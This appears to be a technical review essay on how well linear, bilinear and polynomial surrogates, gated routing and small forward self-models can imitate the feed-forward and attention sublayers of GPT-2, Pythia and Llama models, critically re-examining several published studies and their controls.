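The activation function doesn't explain the differences either. GPT-2 and Pythia both use GELU, yet their second sublayers score 0.95 and 0.45, and their profiles across the twelve depths correlate at about −0.2. Pythia's profile correlates at about 0.7 with that of llama-160m, even though llama-160m has gated sublayers. These correlations are rough because each is based on only twelve points.

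Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural". His data rule out the simple claim that GELU sublayers are nearly linear, but they don't isolate the effect of training. Pythia's attention and feed-forward sublayers receive the same input in parallel, while GPT-2's feed-forward sublayer receives the residual stream after attention has added its output. The two models were also trained on different text. Training one architecture several times from different random seeds and comparing the profiles would be a cleaner test.

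Large differences between sublayers are much more reliable than the individual scores. The eleventh sublayer of GPT-2, whose ceiling rose from 0.67 to 0.74 with more data, averaged only 0.43 in cross-validation. Whipp doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring GPT-2 sublayers. But the third sublayer scored 0.996 in cross-validation too, with almost no variation between splits.

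The profiles are also similar on other kinds of text. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, using the same number of tokens. For each model, the twelve new ceilings correlated with the twelve from Wikipedia at between 0.95 and 0.99. R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, and by about 0.20 at most.

He fitted new linear maps for each book, so this doesn't test whether a map fitted on Wikipedia would work on *Moby-Dick*. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the best linear maps for a sublayer $f$ on corpora $A$ and $B$. The error of the first map on the second corpus is

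$$\mathbb{E}_B\|f - g_A\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_B\|f - g_B\|^2 + \mathbb{E}_B\|g_A - g_B\|^2$$

The cross term vanishes because the error of the best linear map on $B$ is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. Whipp's check concerns only the first term on the right, but a sublayer could have a ceiling of 0.8 on both corpora and still need quite different maps for them. Anyone using a linear surrogate on varied text needs to know the second term as well.

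The two TinyLlama sublayers that Whipp tested have ceilings of 0.04 and 0.07, much lower than any in the table. Correcting for the shortage of training rows raises them to roughly 0.12 to 0.23, which is close to the lowest scores in GPT-2 but still well below llama-160m, which also uses SwiGLU and never scores under 0.37. Two sublayers are too few to show whether larger models are less linear, since neighbouring sublayers in llama-160m can score 0.98 and 0.39.

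### Two kinds of high score

A sublayer can have a high linear ceiling because a linear map predicts most of its output well, or because one direction dominates the output's variance and the map predicts that direction. Whipp distinguishes these cases with two further measurements.

One measure is the effective rank. A matrix of rank $k$ can only produce outputs in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Whipp finds the best linear map of each rank and reports the smallest $k$ that achieves 90% of the full map's R². The other measure is the median R² across output coordinates.

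| Sublayer | Linear ceiling | Effective rank | Median R² per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, third | 0.996 | 1 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.95 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m, fourth | 0.96 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160m, twelfth | 0.99 | 4 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2, first | 0.79 | 202 | 0.63 |
| llama-160m, first | 0.96 | 193 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160m, first | 0.92 | 376 | 0.89 |

Pythia's first sublayer is broadly linear. The linear map needs 376 directions and explains 89% of the variance in a typical coordinate. For GPT-2's third sublayer, the map explains a larger share of the total variance (0.996) but only 16% of the variance in a typical coordinate. A rank-one map gets at least 90% of the way to 0.996, so a single direction must account for about 90% of the output's variance or more. If the map predicted that direction perfectly and explained 16% of the remaining variance, the direction would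 have to account for 99.5% of the total.

The median R² across coordinates can be high even at low rank. Pythia's twelfth sublayer needs only four directions, yet its median coordinate has an R² of 0.90. This can happen when the dominant directions are spread over many coordinates, because each coordinate then contains some of their predictable variance.

Whipp connects the single dominant direction to outlier features but leaves the mechanism open. "Massive activations", which are extremely large values at a few tokens, may explain it more specifically. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that they occur in very few fixed coordinates, and in GPT-2 only at the first token of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) identifies the feed-forward sublayer of one particular layer as their main source. The activations at the affected token become hundreds or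 thousands of times larger than at other tokens.

A few such tokens can account for almost all the variance. Whipp recorded text in windows of 128 tokens, so one row in 128 comes from a first token. If the outputs on those rows were 160 times as large as the typical variation among the other outputs, they would produce 99.5% of the total variance. A linear map could then score near 1 by doing little more than recognising the first token.

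Measurements of the residual stream fit this account. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the largest direction in Pythia-160m holds 21% of the variance after the second layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth. Whipp found a ceiling of 0.96 at rank one at that point. In untrained copies of the model, the share stays near 4 or 5%. In GPT-2, Salfati found that two of the 768 directions hold 90% of the stream's variance after an early layer.

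If this explanation is right, the high scores don't show that these sublayers compute a linear function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the feed-forward sublayer that produces massive activations as a "directional quadratic amplifier", whose output grows with the square of the input's component along a trigger direction. A linear map could still fit well if the recorded inputs form two clusters, with first tokens strongly aligned with the trigger direction and all other tokens barely aligned. A straight line can pass through both clusters whatever curve the sublayer follows between them. The fit would also be stable across corpora, because a first token can attend only to itself, so the preceding text can't influence it. Refitting the maps without the first token of each window would be an easy test of this explanation.

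### Is the remainder made of simple products?

The remainder, which is the part of the output that the best linear map doesn't reproduce, could still have a simple form. Products of pairs of input coordinates are the natural next candidate, particularly for gated sublayers, which multiply two linear functions of the input.

Whipp tested this with a bilinear probe of rank 16. Such a probe adds to the linear map a term of the form

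$$\sum_{k=1}^{16} (x \cdot a_k)(x \cdot b_k)\, c_k$$

where $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ are vectors found by training. Each of the 16 products combines two weighted sums of the input and writes the result along one output direction. Whipp trained only these products and kept the linear part frozen at the least-squares solution.

Adding the products raised R² by a median of less than 0.01 over the 36 sublayers. The largest gain, 0.126, was in Pythia's third sublayer, where it amounts to 37% of the remainder. The gain was unrelated to the size of the remainder (correlation 0.004). In llama-160m, for example, the second sublayer gained 0.078, while the fifth, which has a larger remainder, gained 0.004.

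This result rules out a remainder that consists mainly of a few strong products, but the remainder could still be quadratic, with many weak ones. A SwiGLU sublayer with 3,072 hidden units computes one product per unit. Without the Swish function, the sublayer would be exactly quadratic, yet 16 products might still capture very little of it. If all 3,072 products were independent and equally important, the best 16 would account for about 0.5% of their variance. Whipp interprets the remainder as "higher-order or distributed structure" and limits his negative result to low-rank probes.

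A full quadratic surrogate would answer the question, but Whipp's samples are far too small to determine its coefficients. An input of width 768 has 295,296 distinct squares and pairwise products. With 768 outputs, the surrogate would need about 227 million coefficients, nearly twice GPT-2's total parameter count.

### Deriving the approximation from the weights

When data is scarce, one can calculate the best approximation from the network's weights. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to do this for inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

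Take the ordinary sublayer $\phi(uW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$ and let $z = uW_1 + b_1$ be the inputs to its hidden units. If $u$ is Gaussian, so is $z$, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(u_j, \phi(z_k)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(u_j, z_k)\; \mathbb{E}[\phi'(z_k)]$$

The nonlinearity thus enters only through its average slope. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $u$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(u, z) = \Sigma W_1$. The least-squares formula multiplies by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which cancels $\Sigma$ and leaves

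$$W = W_1 D\, W_2, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z_k)]\big)$$

The best linear map therefore keeps both original weight matrices and replaces each hidden unit's activation function with a constant multiplier. For ReLU, the multiplier is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active.

This also shows when linear maps do badly. For a single ReLU unit with a Gaussian input, the best linear and quadratic approximations have the following scores:

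| Share of inputs on which the unit is active | R², linear | R², quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 16% | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.35 |

A linear function can reproduce most of the output of a unit that is active half the time, and a quadratic function can reproduce almost all of it. Both fit much worse when the unit responds to only one input in forty. A sublayer's score isn't the average of its units' scores, because their errors can cancel or reinforce one another in the output. Still, rarely active units are a plausible reason why a linear map could fail on a sublayer, with or without a few added products.

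Belrose and Rigg report that quadratic approximations explain over 95% of the variance for a small classifier of handwritten digits with one hidden layer. They tested the approximations on samples from a Gaussian mixture that imitates the digits, and they leave transformer sublayers to future work. Even for the digits, the exact quadratic solution was impractical to compute, because with 784 pixels it requires a covariance matrix of about 95 billion entries. They instead started from the solution for a simpler Gaussian and improved it by gradient descent.

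Assuming Gaussian inputs prevents the approximation from picking up accidental features of one dataset, but the assumption may be a poor one for transformer activations. If first tokens form a cluster far from all the others, a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance assigns probability to the gap between them, where the model never produces inputs. A mixture of Gaussians could give the first tokens their own component. For other distributions, Belrose and Rigg recommend starting from their solution and then training on real samples.

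### Higher-degree polynomials

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) subtracted the best linear fit from real GPT-2 activations and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree two to seven. On the 10% of tokens with the largest remainders, the held-out R² was at most 0.06 in the tenth sublayer and 0.26 in the twelfth. He also clustered these tokens in the tenth sublayer and fitted a separate polynomial to each cluster, but no cluster's R² exceeded 0.021. He concludes that the remainder isn't a smooth function, or even a mixture of smooth functions.

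Balogh's polynomial experiment is less decisive than it appears. He first reduced the input to its 50 directions of largest variance to keep the polynomials manageable. Even so, a complete cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms and a complete polynomial of degree seven has about 264 million, while he had only 10,000 high-remainder tokens. The fits must therefore have either omitted most of the products or had far more coefficients than data. Balogh attributes the decline at higher degrees in the tenth sublayer to overfitting.

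Too little data can't be the whole explanation, because the results were similar with only ten directions, where a cubic has 286 terms. But reducing the input also discards information. When Salfati projected GPT-2's residual stream onto 64 directions in the middle layers, he kept about 99% of the variance, yet perplexity rose from 47 to 524. The low-variance directions evidently affect the model's predictions, and a polynomial in 50 directions omits most of them.

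## On which tokens does the nonlinear computation matter?

When a linear map replaces a feed-forward sublayer in GPT-2, the predictions at most positions barely change, and a small share of tokens accounts for most of the damage. Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* is the main study of this pattern. He found that the word itself doesn't predict which tokens are badly affected, and that context predicts it only weakly. He also claimed that some nonlinear sublayers make the model worse, but his control experiment doesn't support this.

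### The cost of replacing one sublayer

Balogh fitted a ridge-regression map to one feed-forward sublayer at a time, replaced the sublayer with it for every token, and measured the rise in perplexity. He did this in GPT-2 Medium and Large and in four Pythia models. He tested only five or six sublayers in each of the three smaller Pythia models.

Replacing any one of GPT-2 Large's 36 sublayers raised perplexity only slightly, by between 0.38% (the sixth) and 3.7% (the thirty-second). In Pythia-2.8B, the increase ranged from 1.9% for the eleventh sublayer to 513% for the first, which took perplexity from 17.7 to about 109. Replacing any one of the eighth to sixteenth sublayers raised perplexity by less than 4%, but the increases were large for sublayers at both ends of the model.

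Balogh thinks the likely reason is Pythia's parallel design, in which the feed-forward sublayer can't use what attention has just computed and so has to do more nonlinear work. Pythia and GPT-2 also differ in how they encode position and in their training text, so this remains a guess. His small fitting sample puts wider models at a disadvantage, but that can't explain the whole gap. Pythia-160M is narrower than GPT-2 Large, yet making the first sublayer linear degrades it by 16.9%, compared with 1.8% for GPT-2 Large.

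These experiments don't appear to have been independently replicated. The closest thing to a replication is that Balogh and Whipp both tested one sublayer, the first in Pythia-160M, and their results disagree. Balogh found that a linear map there raises perplexity by 16.9%, while Whipp found that it adds 52 points. These increases would be equal only if the model had started at a perplexity of about 308, but the GPT-2 and llama-160m models in Whipp's tests started at 64 and 41. Balogh and Whipp fitted their maps to different samples of Wikipedia text, and only Balogh used a ridge penalty, but it's unclear whether either difference explains the disagreement.

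### A gate that chooses token by token

Balogh then trained a gate to decide, for each token, whether to use the linear map or the original sublayer. The gate is a logistic classifier with one weight per input coordinate and a bias:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The gate has $d+1$ parameters, or 1,025 in GPT-2 Medium. It sends tokens with a high $p$ to the original sublayer and the others to the linear map. Its training labels come from comparing the two versions of the sublayer. For each token, $\delta$ measures how much worse the linear map does than the original, and the gate learns to pick out the tokens with a high $\delta$.

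The gate doesn't learn this very well. Its AUC is about 0.6, which means that given one token that needs the nonlinear sublayer and one that doesn't, it scores the first higher about 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Larger gates, with up to 24,000 parameters, did no better.

Such a weak classifier is still useful because the penalty for using the linear map varies so much between tokens. In the thirteenth sublayer of GPT-2 Medium, the median penalty is 0.003 and the 95th percentile is 0.45, 150 times as large. Suppose, for simplicity, that the penalty is 0.45 for 5% of tokens and 0.003 for the rest. The average penalty per token would be 0.025 if the linear map were used everywhere and 0.010 if it were used on a random 40% of tokens. It would be 0.007 if a gate with an AUC of 0.6 chose the 40%, assuming its scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. Most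 of the reduction comes from keeping the original sublayer for 60% of tokens, and the gate's choices reduce what remains by about a quarter.

Balogh's results for the first sublayer of four models suggest that real gates do better than this. The last column is an estimate that multiplies the rise in average loss by the share of tokens and assumes that the increases in loss at different positions add up.

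| Model | Linear map on all tokens | Share of tokens the gate makes linear | Cost with the gate | Estimated cost for a random choice of the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.77% | 53.5% | +0.43% | +0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +1.57% | +2.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +1.29% | +3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +0.13% | +2.0% |

Choosing tokens with the gates in the table does roughly half as much damage as choosing them at random, and in Pythia-1B the reduction is far greater. One possible reason is that AUC counts all tokens that need the nonlinear computation equally, while a gate can prevent much of the damage by catching the few that need it most. Balogh reports the best of several gates for each sublayer, so the figures may also somewhat overstate how well the gates work.

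In GPT-2 Medium, the gates send 39.9% of tokens to the linear map on average. Balogh calculates that this would cut the feed-forward computation by 35% and the whole model's by 21%, but he didn't measure the speedup. The effects of linearising single sublayers are also a poor guide to the effect of linearising many at once. Linearising any one of GPT-2 Medium's middle sublayers raises perplexity by less than 3%, and twelve increases of 3% would compound to 43%, but when Balogh linearised twelve together, perplexity rose by 246%.

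### Does the word decide?

Balogh first hypothesized that function words, such as "the" and "of", need nonlinear processing more than other words do. In his initial data, the correlation between this need and function-word status ranged from 0.18 to 0.62. If this pattern held in general, an engineer could list the words that need the full sublayer and send all the others to the linear map without using a gate.

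The word lists did not generalize to new text. The nonlinear computation's average importance for a word in the original sample was nearly uncorrelated with its average importance for the same word in more WikiText-103 text (correlation 0.041) and in LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction (−0.062). Between the original sample and LAMBADA, this importance fell from 0.42 to 0.08 for "side" and from 0.37 to 0.06 for "on". A regression on 13 token features explained less than 1.3% of the variance in importance. A gate given only the contextual part of the residual stream, which attention and earlier layers had computed, did as well as the full gate.

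Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity is "fully contextual". The word lists are clearly useless for routing, but the near-zero correlations don't establish this stronger conclusion. A word's average dependence on nonlinearity is hard to estimate when a few occurrences depend on it a hundred times as much as the typical one. Words with the highest noisy averages will usually rank lower in a new sample, even if their use hasn't changed. The low correlation within WikiText-103 suggests that the averages are noisy, because the same kind of text should give each word a similar mix of contexts. Splitting one large corpus at random and correlating the word averages from the two halves would test this. If the halves also disagreed, the samples would be too small to show whether words differ.

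Context isn't a strong predictor either. Balogh grouped the inputs to each of three GPT-2 Medium sublayers into 20 clusters and found none in which the nonlinear computation consistently mattered or consistently didn't.

Grammar does seem to matter when need is measured differently. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh ranked 500,000 tokens by the size of the linear map's error in the sublayer's output, regardless of whether the error changed the prediction. In the last sublayer of the smallest GPT-2, one pattern of hidden-unit activity, typical of words such as "a", "and" and "is", was 41 times as common among mildly nonlinear tokens as among the most linear ones. The two findings are compatible if function words reliably produce errors that often don't make the prediction worse, though the findings also come from different models.

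The same paper describes seven hidden units that are active on most tokens and an eighth that is mostly active when they are not. Balogh removed the whole sublayer and sorted the damage by how many of the seven were active:

| Active units out of seven | Share of tokens | Rise in perplexity without the sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 14.7% |
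| 7 | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| All tokens | 100% | 16.9% |

These units therefore indicate where the sublayer matters most. Switching off the eighth unit changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so they don't control where it matters. Removing the sublayer also removes its linear part, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity. Replacing the sublayer with the linear map and sorting the damage in the same way would isolate that effect.

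The activity of hidden units is only slightly useful as a practical test for nonlinearity. The on/off states of eight units identified the most nonlinear quarter of tokens with 79.2% accuracy, compared with 75% for labelling every token "linear". Balogh found no comparable pattern in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but this is weak evidence that those models lack one, because he tested the units with the same index numbers, which are unrelated to the original units.

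Salfati met a similar difficulty when he tried to let easy tokens skip the later layers of Mistral 7B. He attached small prediction heads partway through the model and accepted a head's prediction if its confidence was above a threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.95, the method saved only 6.4% of the computation and raised perplexity from 11.3 to 15.6, because the heads often gave wrong predictions with high confidence.

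### Are some sublayers harmful?

Balogh claims that some of GPT-2's nonlinear sublayers are "actively harmful". Part of his evidence is that gating lowered perplexity for four of the 23 sublayers he gated in GPT-2 Medium, by at most 0.10%, and for 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large, by at most 0.25%. Gains this small could come from choosing the best of several gates, or from testing on Wikipedia, which GPT-2 never saw in training. If a sublayer did more harm than good, replacing it with the linear map on every token should improve the model, but this didn't happen for any sublayer in GPT-2 Large.

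The rest of the evidence comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium. Balogh linearised the middle sublayers one after another, training the remaining parts of the model for 50 steps each time. He compared the results with the original model, which had not been fine-tuned. Perplexity was 9.3% lower with two linear sublayers, the same with five, and 71.9% higher with twelve, even after a further 200 steps.

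He then linearised the eleventh to fourteenth sublayers and trained for 2,000 steps on the full WikiText-103 training set. Perplexity first jumped from 22.98 to 27.09 because of the replacement, then fell to 20.64. This is the 10.2% improvement that the paper reports as a headline result. The comparison that matters is with an ordinary model that had the same amount of fine-tuning:

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity from the original |
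|---|---|
| Four linear sublayers, 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear sublayers, with further training | −13.5% |
| All sublayers intact, ordinary fine-tuning | −14.8% |
| Gated mixture of linear and original sublayers | −17.3% |

The linearised model's final perplexity was about 1.5% higher than that of the control, which had ordinary fine-tuning. The 10.2% improvement therefore came from training on Wikipedia text, and the linear sublayers slightly reduced it.

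Only the gated version beat the control, by about 3%. This model keeps the original nonlinear sublayers, adds the linear maps, and blends the two outputs, with an average weight of 64% on the linear side. It has more parameters than the control, including 262,000 in the gates, so its advantage could come from the extra capacity. Ruling this out would require a control with the same number of added parameters. The gated model also has to compute both outputs, so it saves no computation unless one rounds the gates to select a single output.

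Perplexity on LAMBADA rose throughout, by 38.6% in the model with four linear sublayers and by 19.7% in the gated one. Balogh attributes this to the models specialising on Wikipedia, not to linearisation. His own measurements contradict this, because LAMBADA perplexity was already 36.7% higher right after the replacement, before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning repaired the damage on Wikipedia but not on LAMBADA, whose text is fiction.

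Whipp's comparison of healed surrogates with an equally trained original supports the same conclusion. The original did better in all three sublayers he tested, two from GPT-2 and one from llama-160m. In the eleventh sublayer of GPT-2, the original lowered perplexity by 20.39 and the best surrogate lowered it by 14.36, while the linear map raised it by 2.02.

In a later paper, *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reports that the last sublayer of the smallest GPT-2 lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.020 when all seven of the usual units are active. He suggests that skipping the sublayer on these tokens would improve the predictions, but removing it at these same positions raised perplexity by 10.1%.

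Both measurements can be right, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability and rises sharply when the correct token gets a very low probability. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.50 at one position and 0.10 at another, and removing the sublayer changes these to 0.62 and 0.04. The removal raises the average probability from 0.30 to 0.33, but it also raises perplexity from 4.5 to 6.4. The sublayer therefore helps even in this case, by the measure on which language models are trained.

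### Why a poorly fitted sublayer can be cheap to replace

Whipp's linear maps explain only 22% to 40% of the output variance in the sixth to tenth sublayers of the smallest GPT-2, but Balogh can linearise any sublayer of GPT-2 Large while raising perplexity by less than 4%. These results come from different sizes of GPT-2, so nobody has shown a poor linear fit and a small rise in perplexity in the same sublayer. Whipp's survey does show that a better fit can come with a larger rise in perplexity. In the eleventh sublayer, the linear map fits Pythia-160m better than GPT-2 (0.86 against 0.67), but it raises perplexity by 12 points in Pythia and 5.5 in GPT-2.

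Balogh's explanation is that GELU is close to linear over most of its range and that the small deviations average out across thousands of hidden units. This would make the sublayer's output nearly linear, but Whipp measured the opposite in the middle of GPT-2. The explanation would also apply to Pythia, which uses GELU too. Balogh cites *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* as support, since removing the activation function from a gated sublayer barely hurts performance. But as that paper explains, the sublayer still multiplies two functions of the input, so it isn't linear.

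Balogh also raises the simpler possibility that these sublayers add little to the residual stream, in which case even a bad imitation would do little damage to the predictions. Salfati provides some evidence for this in the smallest GPT-2, where he rounded the weights of one feed-forward sublayer at a time to two bits. This produced a KL divergence of only 0.09 to 0.29 in the sixth to tenth sublayers, the ones that Whipp's maps fit worst, compared with 1.1 in the first and up to 2.1 in the third to fifth.

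Low importance is probably not the whole explanation. In Balogh's experiment, removing the last sublayer of the same model produced an average KL divergence of about 0.23 and the 16.9% rise in perplexity. If removing a middle sublayer does comparable damage, a linear map that raises perplexity by 3% must preserve most of what the later layers use, even though it misses most of the variance.

The map's errors might fall mainly in directions that have little effect on later layers. Salfati found little sign of such directions. When he added small amounts of noise to the residual stream, the predictions were, on average, about equally sensitive to all 768 directions. Real surrogate errors are larger than his noise and differ from token to token, so his result doesn't settle the question.

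A few tokens with large outputs could also lower R² without affecting the average loss much. In the last sublayer, a tenth of tokens have at most two of the seven units active. These tokens produce roughly 30% of the total squared output but only 19% of the loss increase when Balogh removes the sublayer. The effect is present but too small to explain the mismatch, at least in this sublayer. To separate these explanations, someone would have to measure, token by token and in the same sublayers, how well a linear map fits the output and how much the loss rises when the sublayer is removed or replaced with that map.

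## How well can a small network imitate a whole layer, attention included?

A small network with its own attention mechanism can match the direction of a whole layer's output fairly closely, but it is unclear from the published scores how much of the layer's own contribution it reproduces. The main example imitates one layer of Llama 3.2 1B with 43% as many parameters. Other researchers have replaced attention alone. In the later layers of GPT-2, replacing attention with linear maps does less damage than replacing the feed-forward sublayers with them, at least on single sentences.

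### Forward self-models

The Llama surrogate accompanies the paper *Forward Self-Models Learn an Empirical Approximation of Neural Network Computation*. The design allows any number of layers between the input and the predicted output, but both surrogates in *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* cover just one. The Llama surrogate predicts the activations at layer 8 from those at layer 7. The smaller surrogate predicts block 1 from block 0 in a four-layer GPT-2 trained on only 10 million tokens of text.

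Both surrogates are one-layer transformers with a single attention head, so they can use context from earlier positions. The developers trained the Llama surrogate with the usual squared-error loss on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They used 100 million training tokens, over 3,000 times as many as Whipp used for any feed-forward sublayer, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain much of the remaining error.

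The developers describe the Llama surrogate as 2.1% of the size of Llama. This is correct, but it compares a replacement for one layer with a model that has sixteen layers and a large embedding table. The better comparison is with the layer itself. Llama 3.2 1B has a width of 2,048 and a feed-forward hidden width of 8,192. Its 32 attention heads each have a width of 64, and they share eight sets of keys and values, so the key and value matrices are only 2,048 × 512. Leaving out biases and normalisation, the counts are:

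| Part | Llama layer | Its surrogate | Small GPT-2 layer | Its surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 32 of width 64 | 1 of width 128 | 4 of width 64 | 1 of width 64 |
| Attention parameters | 10,485,760 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 65,536 |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 8,192 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 |
| Feed-forward parameters | 50,331,648 | 25,165,824 | 524,288 | 262,144 |
| Total | 60,817,408 | 26,214,400 | 786,432 | 327,680 |
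| Surrogate as a share of the layer | | 43% | | 42% |

The count for the small GPT-2 is based on an assumed hidden width of four times the model's width, the usual ratio. That ratio is consistent with the stated total of 28.9 million parameters if the model has separate input and output tables for GPT-2's usual vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Those tables would hold 25.7 million parameters, so a surrogate nearly half the size of its layer is only about 1% of the model.

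The Llama and small GPT-2 surrogates each have half the feed-forward hidden units of the layer they imitate. Their attention has a tenth of the original parameters in Llama and a quarter in GPT-2. Overall, the Llama surrogate is 2.3 times smaller than its layer, while Whipp's surrogates for single feed-forward sublayers are four to eight times smaller than their targets. A single linear map for the same Llama layer would have 4.2 million parameters, or 7% of the layer's total. *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* lists no score for such a map, so it's unclear how much the surrogate's additional 22 million parameters improve the imitation.

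Replacing this one layer would remove 34.6 million of Llama's 1.24 billion parameters, or 2.8%. How much computation it would save depends on the length of the text, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. For each earlier token, the layer does about 4,096 multiplications and the surrogate does 256. At its maximum length of 2,048 tokens, the surrogate needs about 39% of the layer's multiplications for the last token. At 100,000 tokens the same design would need 11%, but nobody has published a test of whether one head would still be accurate at that length.

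### How much of the update does the surrogate capture?

The Llama surrogate's cosine of 0.937 comes without a copy baseline, as does the small GPT-2 surrogate's 0.972. The missing baseline depends on the size of the layer's update. Let $r$ be the length of the update divided by the length of the input, and suppose that the two are perpendicular. The copy baseline is then

$$\cos(y, x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

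This equals 0.937 when $r$ is 0.37. If Llama's update is typically shorter than 37% of its input, copying the input would have a higher cosine than the surrogate. The threshold for the small GPT-2 is 24%.

The same assumption gives a rough estimate of how much of the update the surrogate reproduces. If a prediction has the best possible length, its squared error is a fraction $1 - \cos^2$ of the output's squared length. For a cosine of 0.937, this is 12.2%. The update accounts for a fraction $r^2/(1+r^2)$ of the output's squared length, so the share of the update that the surrogate captures is

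$$1 - \frac{0.122\,(1 + r^2)}{r^2}$$

| Length of update relative to input | Cosine from copying | Share of the update captured at a cosine of 0.937 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.958 | below zero |
| 0.37 | 0.937 | about 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.894 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 0.800 | 66% |
| 1.00 | 0.707 | 76% |

The published cosine is compatible with a surrogate that captures three-quarters of the update and with one that captures none of it. The lowest rows of the table are more plausible than the top one. A standard one-layer transformer adds its sublayers' outputs to its input, so it can copy the input by setting those outputs to zero. If the surrogate has this design, training should have given it a lower squared error than copying. Its average cosine could still be lower than that of copying, because squared error gives more weight to tokens with large activations. Anyone with the model and a few thousand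 tokens of text could compute the copy baseline and determine which case holds.

The KL recovery of 74% gives more reason to think that the surrogate does something useful, although the baseline that counts as 0% is unknown. All the scores are also averages over tokens, so they don't show whether the remaining error comes from the reduced attention or from the smaller feed-forward sublayer.

### Linear maps compared with copying

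In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din and colleagues compared linear surrogates with copying. They recorded activations at one random position in each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, using the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer version of BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They then fitted a matrix for every pair of layers, from adjacent layers to the first and last. On 3,000 other sentences, the linear maps had a higher R² than copying in both models.

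Copying did especially badly in BERT, failing completely between most layers. The paper takes this as a sign that every BERT layer changes the activations substantially. The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast with GPT-2, for two reasons. First, BERT follows the 2017 transformer design, in which layer normalisation rescales the residual stream after every addition. Second, the BERT data came only from masked positions, where the model has to turn a vector for a blank into one for a particular word.

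These maps replace both the attention and feed-forward sublayers, though they act on one position at a time. When Yom Din and colleagues used them to jump from an early layer of GPT-2 to the end, the most likely next token matched the full model's in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the full model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82%. For many tokens, then, the stream at that position already contains enough information for a reasonable guess at the model's final prediction without further attention.

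The maps also worked on text from a different source, which Whipp didn't test. Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps on news sentences and used them on Wikipedia, then did the reverse. In the 24-layer GPT-2, agreement with the full model's top token fell by an average of 5.5% across layers in the first case and 8% in the second. In BERT it changed by about 1% or less. Wikipedia and news are both edited prose, so code or conversation would be a harder test.

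In the 24-layer GPT-2, some mixtures of real layers and linear maps matched the full model's predictions better than a single linear map replacing all the remaining layers. The R² of each map was a good guide to which layers to keep, but only in about half of the range tested.

Their maps also saved computation when the model could stop at a different layer for each token. With a target of 95% agreement with the full model, the 24-layer GPT-2 skipped an average of 3.3 layers using linear maps and 1.4 by copying the stream to the end. The gain over copying is therefore modest, at about two layers in 24.

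### Replacing attention alone

Yom Din and colleagues next asked which part of a layer best tolerates a linear replacement. For each attention sublayer in the 24-layer GPT-2, they fitted a matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\sum_s \big\| A\,\mathrm{LN}(x_s) - \mathrm{Attn}_s \big\|^2$$

where $x_s$ is the stream at the chosen position in sentence $s$ and $\mathrm{Attn}_s$ is the attention output at the same position. The matrix never receives the vectors at other positions. It has to predict what attention will fetch from the vector that is already there.

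They then chose a starting layer and replaced attention in every layer after it, keeping the original feed-forward and normalisation steps, so no information could move between positions from that point on. In parallel experiments, they kept attention and replaced either all the later feed-forward sublayers or all the later normalisation steps.

When they started at about the seventh layer or later, these partial replacements each preserved the model's predictions better than a single linear map that replaced all the remaining layers. Replacing attention harmed the predictions least. The paper suggests that "contextualization often exhausts itself in early layers", and that attention in late layers adds important information only in more delicate cases.

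The finding is surprising, since attention is the only part of the layer that uses context. But the experiment makes attention easier to imitate in two ways. First, the texts are single sentences, which contain few earlier tokens, so the model has little to retrieve late in the computation. In a long document, a late layer might need to find a name or a definition from several pages earlier. A network whose only input is the current token's vector could not supply that information unless earlier layers had already added it to the vector.

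How errors spread also depends on which sublayers the linear maps replace. When they replace the later feed-forward sublayers, they introduce errors at every position, and the remaining attention sublayers carry those errors between positions. *Jump to Conclusions* raises this possibility, describing the attention computation as eroding after a few layers. When linear maps replace attention, errors at other positions can't reach the scored position. Replacing one sublayer at a time would reduce this difference.

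A comparison with deletion would also help. If removing late attention did as little damage as replacing it, the result could not be credited to the linear maps. The experiment instead compares the partial replacements with linear maps that replace the whole remaining computation.

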